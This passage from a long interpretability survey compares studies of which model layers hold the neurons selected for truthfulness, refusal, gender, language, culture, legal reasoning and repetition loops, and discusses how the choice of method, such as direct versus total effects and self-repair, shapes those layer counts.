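The evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing its 37 chosen neurons lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. Zeroing the chosen neurons also lowered accuracy by about 7 points on MMLU and 8 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

For legal questions, the layers containing the most influential neurons varied by model. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) covers seven legal tasks and includes models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. In Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B, the most influential neurons showed a mild tendency to lie in the middle MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B did not follow this pattern. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the neurons were spread over all layers, both in the MLPs and in the parts of attention that compute queries and keys.

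Within each model, however, the seven tasks had broadly similar layer distributions. The similarity remained after the researchers removed neurons that were influential across tasks, so a shared group of general-purpose neurons doesn't explain it. They also point out that earlier studies with middle-layer results used short, single-text prompts about fairly general knowledge rather than legal reasoning.

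*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* provides the clearest late-layer result. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports the top 200 neurons found by contrasting pairs of prompts, for three behaviours: refusing a request, naming capitals and subject-verb agreement. The shares in the last three layers were:

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
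|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.0% | 58.0% |
| Capitals | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| An even spread | 18.8% | 8.3% |

Qwen's shares are lower only because it has 36 layers and Llama has 16. Its neurons are more concentrated at the end, where their share is about seven to eight times what an even spread would give, compared with four to five times for Llama. At least 95% of the Qwen neurons were in the last quarter of the model for every behaviour. The versions of these models without instruction tuning had similar distributions, so instruction tuning doesn't cause the late concentration of refusal neurons.

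The result for capitals contrasts with the middle layers found by Meng and colleagues, and the result for agreement contrasts with the 18-neuron circuit found by Yao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues' Pythia model also has 16 layers, but only the eight neurons that act at the last word of the prompt are near the end, while the other ten act at the subject in earlier layers. Counting only neurons at the last word would have missed those ten, so a layer distribution is hard to interpret without the neurons' positions in the prompt.

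Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found safety-related neurons mainly in self-attention layers. A search limited to MLP neurons would miss those.

### Languages, gender, culture and personality

Many researchers choose neurons by what activates them instead of by their effect on the output. This is common in work on multilingual models, where a neuron counts as language-specific if it is active mainly for one language or a few. A neuron chosen this way may have little effect on the output, so its layer is weaker evidence about what causes a behaviour.

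According to *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that language-specific neurons in older models were concentrated in the early and late layers. In three newer models, Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse, *Language Arithmetics* found these neurons mostly in later layers. It also cites two studies that located language-specific autoencoder features in the middle to late layers.

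*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) still reports the two peaks, both for a new method and for LAPE, an older method that looks for neurons active much more often for some languages than for others. The new method's neurons were more tightly clustered at the two ends of the network.

Similar layer distributions can hide large differences in the neurons themselves. The paper compares LAPE's neurons with a set labelled SLN, and the counts for the first ten layers show how little they overlap:

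| Layers | LAPE | SLN | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 22 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 90 | 91 | 34 |
| 4–9 | 129 | 35 | 11 |
| Total | 275 | 164 | 49 |

The total overlap between the two sets is 0.13. Both peak in layer 3, where they have almost the same number of neurons, but most of each set's neurons there are not in the other. Two methods can therefore select neurons from the same layer without selecting the same neurons. Layer 3 also accounts for most of the early peak in the SLN set, which a label such as "early layers" would hide.

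*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked neurons linked to particular concepts through the training of a multilingual model. Before training, when the weights were random, the first layer had the most of these neurons, and its lead grew up to step 1,000. By step 100,000 the distribution looked different, with many neurons in the first layers and the fewest in layer 10, and it barely changed after that. A random network already shows a concentration in the first layer, so anyone who finds one in a trained model should run the same selection on an untrained copy.

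*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) applies a new method for selecting gender-related neurons to two datasets. In Llama 3.1, 47.3% and 41.1% of the chosen neurons were in layers 0 to 5, compared with 78.4% and 90.8% in Qwen 2.5. If the neurons were spread evenly across a 30-layer model, six layers would hold 20% of them, so the chosen neurons are strongly concentrated in the early layers of both models.

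The paper also applied two older methods, LAPE and sNeuron-TST. The neurons LAPE chose were more scattered across the layers, with a notable share in the middle and later ones. sNeuron-TST takes a fixed number of neurons from every layer, so its distribution was necessarily even.

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two methods, CULNIG and CAPE, chose neurons from different layers of the same model. The neurons CULNIG found for questions about culture generally were concentrated in the shallow to middle MLPs of every model examined, including versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Phi and Falcon. CULNIG also found neurons specific to Chinese culture mainly in the shallow to middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, but CAPE found them in deeper layers.

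The layers seem to vary more for personality traits. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) chose the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 that responded most selectively to each of several traits. Most were in two bands, around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons for agreeableness were common from the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness were sparse there and became more common in the middle and late layers. The method and model were the same for every trait, so the differences come from the traits or the prompts used to represent them.

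### The studies compared

The table is ordered roughly from sets concentrated in early layers to sets concentrated in late ones. The last row is separate because its result depends on the model.

| Study | Model | Task or topic | Unit | How chosen | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Gender bias | Entries of a layer's representation | Individual effects, about 4% | Mostly embedding and first layer |
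| *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Gender | Neurons | New method | 41–47% (Llama) and 78–91% (Qwen) in layers 0–5 |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Gender bias | MLP output coordinates | PGB-CT, 5% | More from the first layer than top-k |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Gender bias | Attention heads | PGB-CT and greedy search, 20% | Favour the first layer, avoid layer 10 |
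| *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* | Several, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 | Culture | MLP neurons | CULNIG | Shallow to middle |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Facts | Whole vectors | Restoring after noise | Middle MLPs |
| Yan and colleagues | LLaMA-13B | Variable binding | Heads and MLPs | PGB-CT, 10 components | Heads in layers 11–21 of 40, MLPs 5 and 6 |
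| Li and colleagues | Six models, 3–13 billion parameters | Truthful answers | MLP and attention neurons | Integrated gradients, 35–655 neurons | Middle, with some later |
| *Psychological Concept Neurons* | Llama 3 | Personality traits | Neurons | Selectivity, 1,000 per trait | Bands at 6–11 and 16–19 |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Multilingual | Languages | Neurons | LAPE and a new method | Both ends |
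| Yao and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Agreement | Activation neurons | RelP and pruning by hand, 18 neurons | Ten in layers 1–12, eight in 14–15 |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Five models, 2–4 billion parameters | Six tasks | Heads and MLPs | Top 10% on half of examples | Earliest of the four sets with integrated gradients, latest with RelP |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | The same five | Six tasks | Activation neurons | Top 10% on half of examples | Mostly later, between the two sets above |
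| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Gender bias | MLP output coordinates | Top-k, 5% | More from later layers than PGB-CT |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse | Languages | Neurons | Language selectivity | Mostly later |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B | Refusal, capitals, agreement | Neurons | Contrasting prompts, top 200 | 83–87% (Llama) and 58–69% (Qwen) in the last three layers |
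| *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* | Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS | Seven legal tasks | MLP and attention neurons | Most influential neurons | Middle in Gemma, all layers in Qwen |

Five of these studies used Llama 3.1, and the neurons they chose span nearly the whole depth of the model. Gender neurons were concentrated in the first six layers, culture neurons in the shallow to middle layers, truth neurons in the middle layers, and language neurons in the later layers. The legal neurons didn't follow the middle-layer pattern. The studies differed in method as well as topic, so either could explain why the layers differ.

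Comparisons within a study can separate the two. In four cases, researchers kept the model and topic fixed and changed only the method: gender bias in GPT-2 medium, gender in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Chinese culture in Gemma 3 12B, and the six tasks of Li and Subramani. Each time, the chosen neurons came from different layers. The main counterexample is the two language methods that both found neurons at the two ends of the network, though they differed in how tightly the neurons clustered there.

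Changing the task while keeping the method usually had less effect on which layers the neurons came from. The seven legal tasks had similar layer distributions within each model, and the neurons chosen for refusal, capitals and agreement were all near the end of the network. Personality traits and the top 1% for addition in Gemma are exceptions. However, tasks in the same study often share a format, which could make their distributions more similar than they would be with more varied prompts.

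Changing the model has a less predictable effect. Culture and truth neurons were spread across the layers in much the same way in every model tested, but the distribution of legal neurons varied between models. Gender neurons were concentrated in early layers about twice as strongly in Qwen 2.5 as in Llama 3.1.

Gender has the most consistent result, since three studies using different units and methods found a preference for the first layers. But in two of them, another method applied to the same model found a larger share in later layers. For facts and truthfulness, several results favor the middle layers, and the main conflicting result is the late-layer one for capitals.

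## What the layer counts say about the route information takes

Even if most of the neurons chosen for a behaviour are in layers 20 to 25, the count alone doesn't show that the model does the relevant processing there. The same route through the same model can produce a count concentrated in early layers or in late ones, depending on which kind of effect the researcher ranks neurons by.

### Total and direct effects

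A neuron's direct effect reaches the logits only through the residual stream. Its total effect, which ordinary patching measures, also includes any effect it has by changing what later layers compute.

Suppose an early neuron has a total effect of 1.0 on the logit difference, and 0.9 of this passes through one late neuron:

| Neuron | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 1.0 |
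| Late | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The early neuron has the larger total effect, but the late neuron's direct effect is nine times that of the early one. A researcher who keeps only the top neuron will therefore place the behaviour near the start or the end of the model depending on which effect they rank by, although the circuit is the same.

Longer chains make the difference larger. If five neurons in layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 each pass the whole signal to the next, all five have a total effect of 1.0, but only the last has a direct effect. Ranking by total effect therefore selects neurons from all five layers, while ranking by direct effect selects only the neuron in layer 25.

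Direct effects are easy to calculate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) write the correct token's logit as a sum over components, treating the final normalisation as linear for a given prompt. If a component adds the vector $C$ to the residual stream at the last position, and $W$ is the direction that raises the correct token's logit, the component's direct effect is $W \cdot C$.

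A neuron scores highly on this measure if its column of the down-projection points towards the right word, and most such neurons are in late layers. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took each token in GPT-2 Large's vocabulary and found the neuron whose column matched it best. These neurons tended to be in the later of the model's 36 layers, so the researchers concentrated on the last five.

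They then looked for the attention heads that activate these neurons. Neuron 364 in layer 31 promotes the word "number". One head activates it in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "mobile number". When a sentence starts with "Taken together", a third head activates a different neuron in layer 31, which promotes "together". If the paper's index counts heads layer by layer, that third head is in layer 6, so its output stays in the residual stream for 25 layers before it activates the neuron. Ranking components by direct effect would identify the neurons in layer 31 but miss the heads that detect the phrase.

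### Counting neurons and measuring flow

Counting neurons by layer also gives each selected neuron equal weight. Suppose one neuron in layer 3 passes its signal to 100 neurons in layer 20, and each of those contributes 0.01 to the output. The same information passes through both layers, but if all 101 neurons are selected, 100 of them are in layer 20. With k = 1, only the layer 3 neuron is selected, because its total effect of 1.0 is the largest.

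Adding up the scores in each layer avoids this problem, since both layers then get 1.0. If the model responds linearly, as it does in RelP's backward pass, the total-effect scores of all the neurons in a layer's MLP add up to the part of the output that passes through that MLP, because each route through the network passes through it at most once. The sums for different layers can add up to more than the whole output, because one route can pass through several MLPs.

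Even this sum leaves out information that bypasses the MLPs in the residual stream. If an attention head in layer 13 reads a word's embedding directly, the MLPs in layers 0 to 12 may get no credit, although the information was in the stream throughout. A layer with few selected neurons may therefore still carry all the information the behaviour depends on.

### Where the prompts differ

In a paired comparison, all the information that distinguishes the two prompts enters at the changed word. At that position, the first MLP receives only the word's embedding and whatever the first attention layer has brought from earlier words, so its output depends mostly on which word it is. Replacing all of that output should therefore have nearly the same effect as replacing the word. The size of the remaining difference depends on how much of the useful information the MLP supplies, because the original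 embedding stays in the residual stream.

This would fit the damage that Yao and colleagues saw when they ablated the layer 0 MLP at the subject. If first-layer outputs do stand in for the word, a large share of selected neurons in the first layer mainly shows where the difference between the prompts enters the model, not where the model turns "nurse" into a preference for "she".

At the other end of the model, in the last layer, an MLP neuron can affect the next word only if it acts at the final position, because no attention layer follows to move its output there. A researcher who patches only at the subject will therefore find no effect in the last layer, however important that layer is.

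### Units, vector sizes and scoring rules

The choice of unit can change how many top units come from each layer, even when the model, task and scoring method stay the same. Arora and colleagues compared the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, scored by integrated gradients. The top activation neurons were spread fairly evenly over the layers, while the top MLP output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two. The top residual stream units came somewhat more from later layers, and the top attention outputs were concentrated in a few scattered layers.

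All of these describe the same computation on the same sentences. The activation neurons suggest that the model works on agreement throughout much of its depth, whereas a researcher who had looked only at output coordinates might have concluded that this happens at the very end.

One possible cause is that the vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, since every layer adds to them. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 after an early layer and 100 after a late one. A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 changes the stream by about 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. Each block rescales its input, so the early change has more influence on the blocks right after it.

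The direct effect of a vector of length 1 is the same wherever it is added, because the final normalisation divides the sum by its final length. But a stream can grow that much only if later layers add longer vectors. The differences between prompts are then likely to be larger in those layers, which makes their direct effects larger. Growth in the stream can therefore favour early layers through indirect effects and late layers through direct ones. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the task and the unit.

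The scoring rules may also bias which layers the neurons come from. Early neurons have more attention layers after them, so they probably lose more credit when RelP freezes attention patterns. This could be one reason why Li and Subramani found that RelP selected neurons from later layers than integrated gradients did, although they didn't test this explanation.

### Later layers that compensate

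When a researcher removes a component, later components often change and restore part of the output. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Compensation can push a total-effect ranking towards late layers. Suppose an early neuron and a late neuron each contribute 0.5, and later layers restore 0.3 when the early neuron is removed. The early neuron then has a total effect of 0.2 and ranks well below the late one, which has fewer layers after it to compensate.

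It is less clear how often this happens to early neurons. Rushing and Nanda tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. But their measure starts from a head's direct effect, which is close to zero for an early head that works entirely through later layers. By this definition, later layers have little to repair, so the concentration of self-repair in late layers may partly reflect their measure.

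The limited evidence from other kinds of transformer suggests that changes to early layers may be harder to recover from. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data, and reports that performance in one of them, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover after interventions on early layers. Those interventions changed whole layers, so changing single neurons in a language model could have quite different effects.

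Some self-repair needs no change in any later neuron or head. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size $S$. If removing a component shrinks the stream to size $S'$, every remaining contribution is divided by a smaller number. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the normalisation,

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

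where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 that falls to zero, and a stream that shrinks just enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling hides almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

This problem affects the logit difference less. If the model prefers the correct word by 2 logits, the same rescaling restores only 0.04. This may partly explain why *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which used a logit difference, attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to rescaling. The paper also studied different components and a different task.

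Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest of the compensation isn't really a reaction to the removal. They asked four models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. In Llama 3 8B, this was a single neuron in layer 18. The researchers gradually moved these core neurons from their original values to their counterfactual ones and measured how the contribution of other components changed.

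Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the counterfactual value. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

For example, with $\text{own}_r = -0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, −0.1 at the halfway point and +0.3 at the counterfactual value. Its response to the core neuron is the same throughout, so its opposition fades as the core neuron's signal does, even though it appears to be compensating for the intervention.

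Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If compensation began only once the signal fell below some level, the points should have followed a bend instead of a line.

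*The Hydra Effect* had already described something similar at the level of whole layers. It reports that one attention layer can compensate for another, and also that late MLP layers lower the probability of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. If an ablation lowers that token's probability, these MLPs suppress it less, and the result looks like repair.

If later neurons respond linearly to changes in an early neuron, the gradient in the intact model already includes that response, so attribution scores and patching will both understate the early neuron's own contribution. If later neurons respond only after a removal, patching will include the compensation but the gradient won't, so the two methods could select neurons from different layers.

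Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original effect. The straight lines don't refute this, because they describe averages on one narrow task, while Rushing and Nanda looked at individual tokens in varied text.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that direct effects become less reliable further from the output, which they say is why earlier researchers found compensating components only in late layers. They measured total effects to avoid this problem. But they chose most of their candidates by looking for components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and Neo and colleagues' results suggest that such neurons will mostly be in late layers too. The examples Ahmad and colleagues feature are in layer 23 of Llama, 38 of Gemma, 27 of Qwen and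 31 of Mistral. To search for compensating neurons in early layers, researchers would need to choose candidates in some other way.

### Why two methods chose different layers for gender bias

These effects may explain why, in GPT-2 medium, Yan and colleagues found that their learned mask favoured the first layer while top-k selection favoured later ones. They don't explain the contrast themselves, so this is an inference.

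Swapping the profession word has an average effect on the odds of about 116, or roughly 4.8 on the logit difference. If the first layer's 1,024 output coordinates carried all of this effect in equal parts, each would account for only about 0.005 of the 4.8. The most effective single coordinate in the whole model has an effect of 0.023, so hundreds of later coordinates could outrank a typical first-layer coordinate even though the first layer carried the entire effect. Top-k selection would then favour later layers, but a mask search could find the first layer's joint effect because it changes many coordinates together.

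The search would also tend to drop the later coordinates. Once the first layer's output resembles the one for "man", later layers compute values closer to their counterfactual ones without being patched. Patching them too adds less, so the penalty on the size of the set removes them. The same kind of redundancy causes top-k selection to count one signal twice.

Using output coordinates probably skews the top-k set further toward late layers. Arora and colleagues found that the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in Llama's last layers, even though the activation neurons were not. They used a different model, task and scoring method, but the same could easily happen in GPT-2.

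However, near-replacement of the word can't be the full explanation, because the mask changed the odds far more than the swap did. The 23 later layers can amplify an exaggerated signal that starts in the first layer, so the first-layer preference could come partly from an objective that rewards exaggeration.

Two experiments would test this account. The first would patch the entire first-layer MLP output at the profession word. If the effect is close to 116, replacing that output is almost the same as replacing the word, but if it is close to zero, the explanation fails. The second would repeat the top-k selection with activation neurons. If the preference for later layers disappears, it came mostly from the choice of unit.

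If the account is right, both sets of neurons could lie on one route. The profession's identity would enter at the first layer, the residual stream and attention would carry it forward, and later layers would turn it into a preference between pronouns. The mask would then have selected neurons mainly from the start of this route, and top-k selection from further along.

### Evidence on the routes themselves

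A better way to learn about routes is to measure which words a neuron depends on and where its output takes effect. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The researchers picked 128 random MLP neurons from each layer and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They then used RelP to divide the neuron's activation among the tokens of the passage. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for most neurons' activity only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depended increasingly on text further back.

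The output-side analysis used 100 documents to find the neuron in each layer that contributed most to predicting each next token. More than half the time, the top neuron in layer 0 was at a position before the one where the prediction was made. In later layers, the top neuron was more often at the position where the prediction was made.

These results support a broad picture in which early neurons process words near where they occur, attention carries the results to later positions, and late neurons act at the position where the model makes its prediction. They also give some support for treating first-layer outputs as a stand-in for the word. But Arora and colleagues sampled neurons at random, so the picture may not fit neurons selected for a particular behaviour. And because they used RelP, the measurements don't cover how the model computes its attention patterns.

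The agreement neurons in the same family of models fit this picture more specifically. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the list of 100 top-scoring entries from the neuron-basis experiments breaks down by word as follows:

| Word | Entries | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "secretaries" | 14 | 12–25 |
| "near" | 4 | 15–19 |
| "cars" | 82 | Mostly late |

According to Arora and colleagues, the neurons at the noun and the word after it generally represent whether the noun is singular or plural, while those at the last word represent the form of the coming verb. The 14 highest-scoring neurons are all at the last word, in layers 21 to 31. A researcher who kept only those would see the behaviour as occurring only in late layers. But the two prompts differ only at "secretaries", so any information the late neurons carry about the subject's number must have come from that word.

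The noun's own neurons may matter to the route despite their low scores. Several neurons share the work, and some of the information may bypass them, because the embedding of "secretaries" already differs from that of "secretary" and attention can copy that difference forward.

### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Many researchers locate a behaviour because they want to change it, as Meng and colleagues did with facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified by tracing can differ from the layer where editing works best. This weakened the practical argument for tracing, but it didn't show that the tracing results were wrong.

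*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different behaviour. Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in repetition loops when listing many items. When asked for the 88 constellations, E2B, the smallest model tested, named the first 47 mostly correctly and then filled the remaining places with "Volans".

To locate the problem, the researchers recorded a response that had fallen into a loop and set the output of each layer's attention or MLP to zero in turn. In E2B, doing this in layers 13 to 15 changed the probability of the repeated token most, but edits there didn't work best. After trying edits in several layers and generating complete responses with each, the researchers changed one neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 12. They multiplied the layer 10 neuron's output weights by −0.8, which reversed its effect,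 and tripled the layer 12 neuron's output weights. Reversing the layer 10 neuron alone eliminated the loops on the prompts used for the search.

Zeroing a layer shows how it affects the next token once a loop is under way, whereas generating a whole response shows what affects whether the model enters a loop at all. An edit in layer 10 could prevent a loop that layers 13 to 15 would otherwise sustain.

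In the other three models, the edits were in layers that the search had pointed to:

| Model | Strongest signal | Edited layers | Units edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13–15 | 10 and 12 | 2 neurons |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18 | 18 | 3 neurons |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21–26 | 21–22 | 3 experts |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 36 | 1,062 neurons |

(An expert is one of several alternative MLPs in a layer. The model uses only a few of them for each token.) This agreement arises partly because the researchers used the signal to decide which layers to try.

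The signal was also unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six other looping responses per model, and the layer with the strongest signal never matched the one they originally selected. The neuron rankings were almost as unreliable. In E4B, the top 100 neurons for two responses to the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.097. So the mismatch in E2B may come partly from locating the loop in a single response, not only from a real difference between where a behaviour is visible and where an edit can change it.

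Such differences are also to be expected because, in the example with two neurons, a researcher could change the answer by editing either neuron or by adding a suitable vector to the stream anywhere between them. A successful edit shows that the model responds to changes at that point, but neither a successful edit nor a failed one shows whether the original information was stored there.

### Checks on a claim about layers

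The easiest check is to compare the chosen neurons with random ones from the same layers. If 60% of the chosen neurons are in layer 20, 60% of each random set should be too. Suppose removing the chosen set lowers accuracy by 30 points, while removing random sets lowers it by 2 points when they are drawn from the whole model and by 25 when they are matched by layer. Most of the damage then comes from layer 20's sensitivity, and the particular neurons matter much less.

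Lazaridis and colleagues ran a control of this kind, using five random edits per model, matched for layers, edit type and number of units. The chosen edits clearly stood out from the random ones in E4B, in E2B without reasoning, and in the 31B model with reasoning. They didn't stand out in the 26B model or in E2B with reasoning, so the reduction in loops there is weak evidence that the chosen units were special.

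Taking the same number of neurons from each layer allows a fairer comparison between layers. A researcher can patch the 50 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, one layer at a time, and compare the effects. The comparison then doesn't depend on where a single cut-off falls in a ranking of the whole model.

Patching the groups in pairs then gives a first indication of the routes. Suppose the groups in layers 5 and 20 change the logit difference by 1.0 and 0.9 when patched separately. A joint effect near 1.9 suggests separate routes, while one near 1.0 suggests the groups lie on the same route or overlap in some other way. Patching all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium would take about 12 minutes at the speed of Yan and colleagues' sweep.

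To test whether two groups lie on one route, the researcher can patch the early group while holding the late group at its original values. In the two-neuron example, patching the early neuron has an effect of 1.0, which falls to 0.1 when the late neuron is held fixed, so 0.9 must have passed through the late neuron. Holding all later attention and MLP outputs fixed measures the direct effect in the same way. These runs put the model into combinations of values that it would never produce on its own, so it is worth also running the reverse test, which patches the late group with the values it takes when only the early group has changed. If the route is right, this should have an effect of 0.9.

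The most detailed option is to score the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for the 1,000 highest-scoring agreement neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each prompt. For a source neuron $s$ and a target neuron $t$,

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{part of } t\text{'s activation due to } s}{t\text{'s activation}} \times t\text{'s attribution score}.$$

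If $t$ has a score of 0.9 and $s$ is responsible for two thirds of its activation, the flow is 0.6.

They compared a version that counts only direct connections with one that also includes paths through intermediate MLP neurons. Keeping about 100,000 direct connections preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. The direct version did better than both the other version and integrated gradients, probably because including indirect paths credits the same route to several connections.

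A network of 100,000 connections is still far too large to read as a route. Adding up the flow between groups of neurons, for instance from layers 12 to 20 at the noun to layers 25 to 31 at the last word, could make it readable. But the tracing starts from neurons that have already been selected, so it can't reveal a route through neurons that the original ranking missed. Measuring how much of each late neuron's activation the selected neurons explain would show how complete the route is. It is nearly complete if they explain 90%, whereas 30% would mean that most of the information reaches that neuron some other way.
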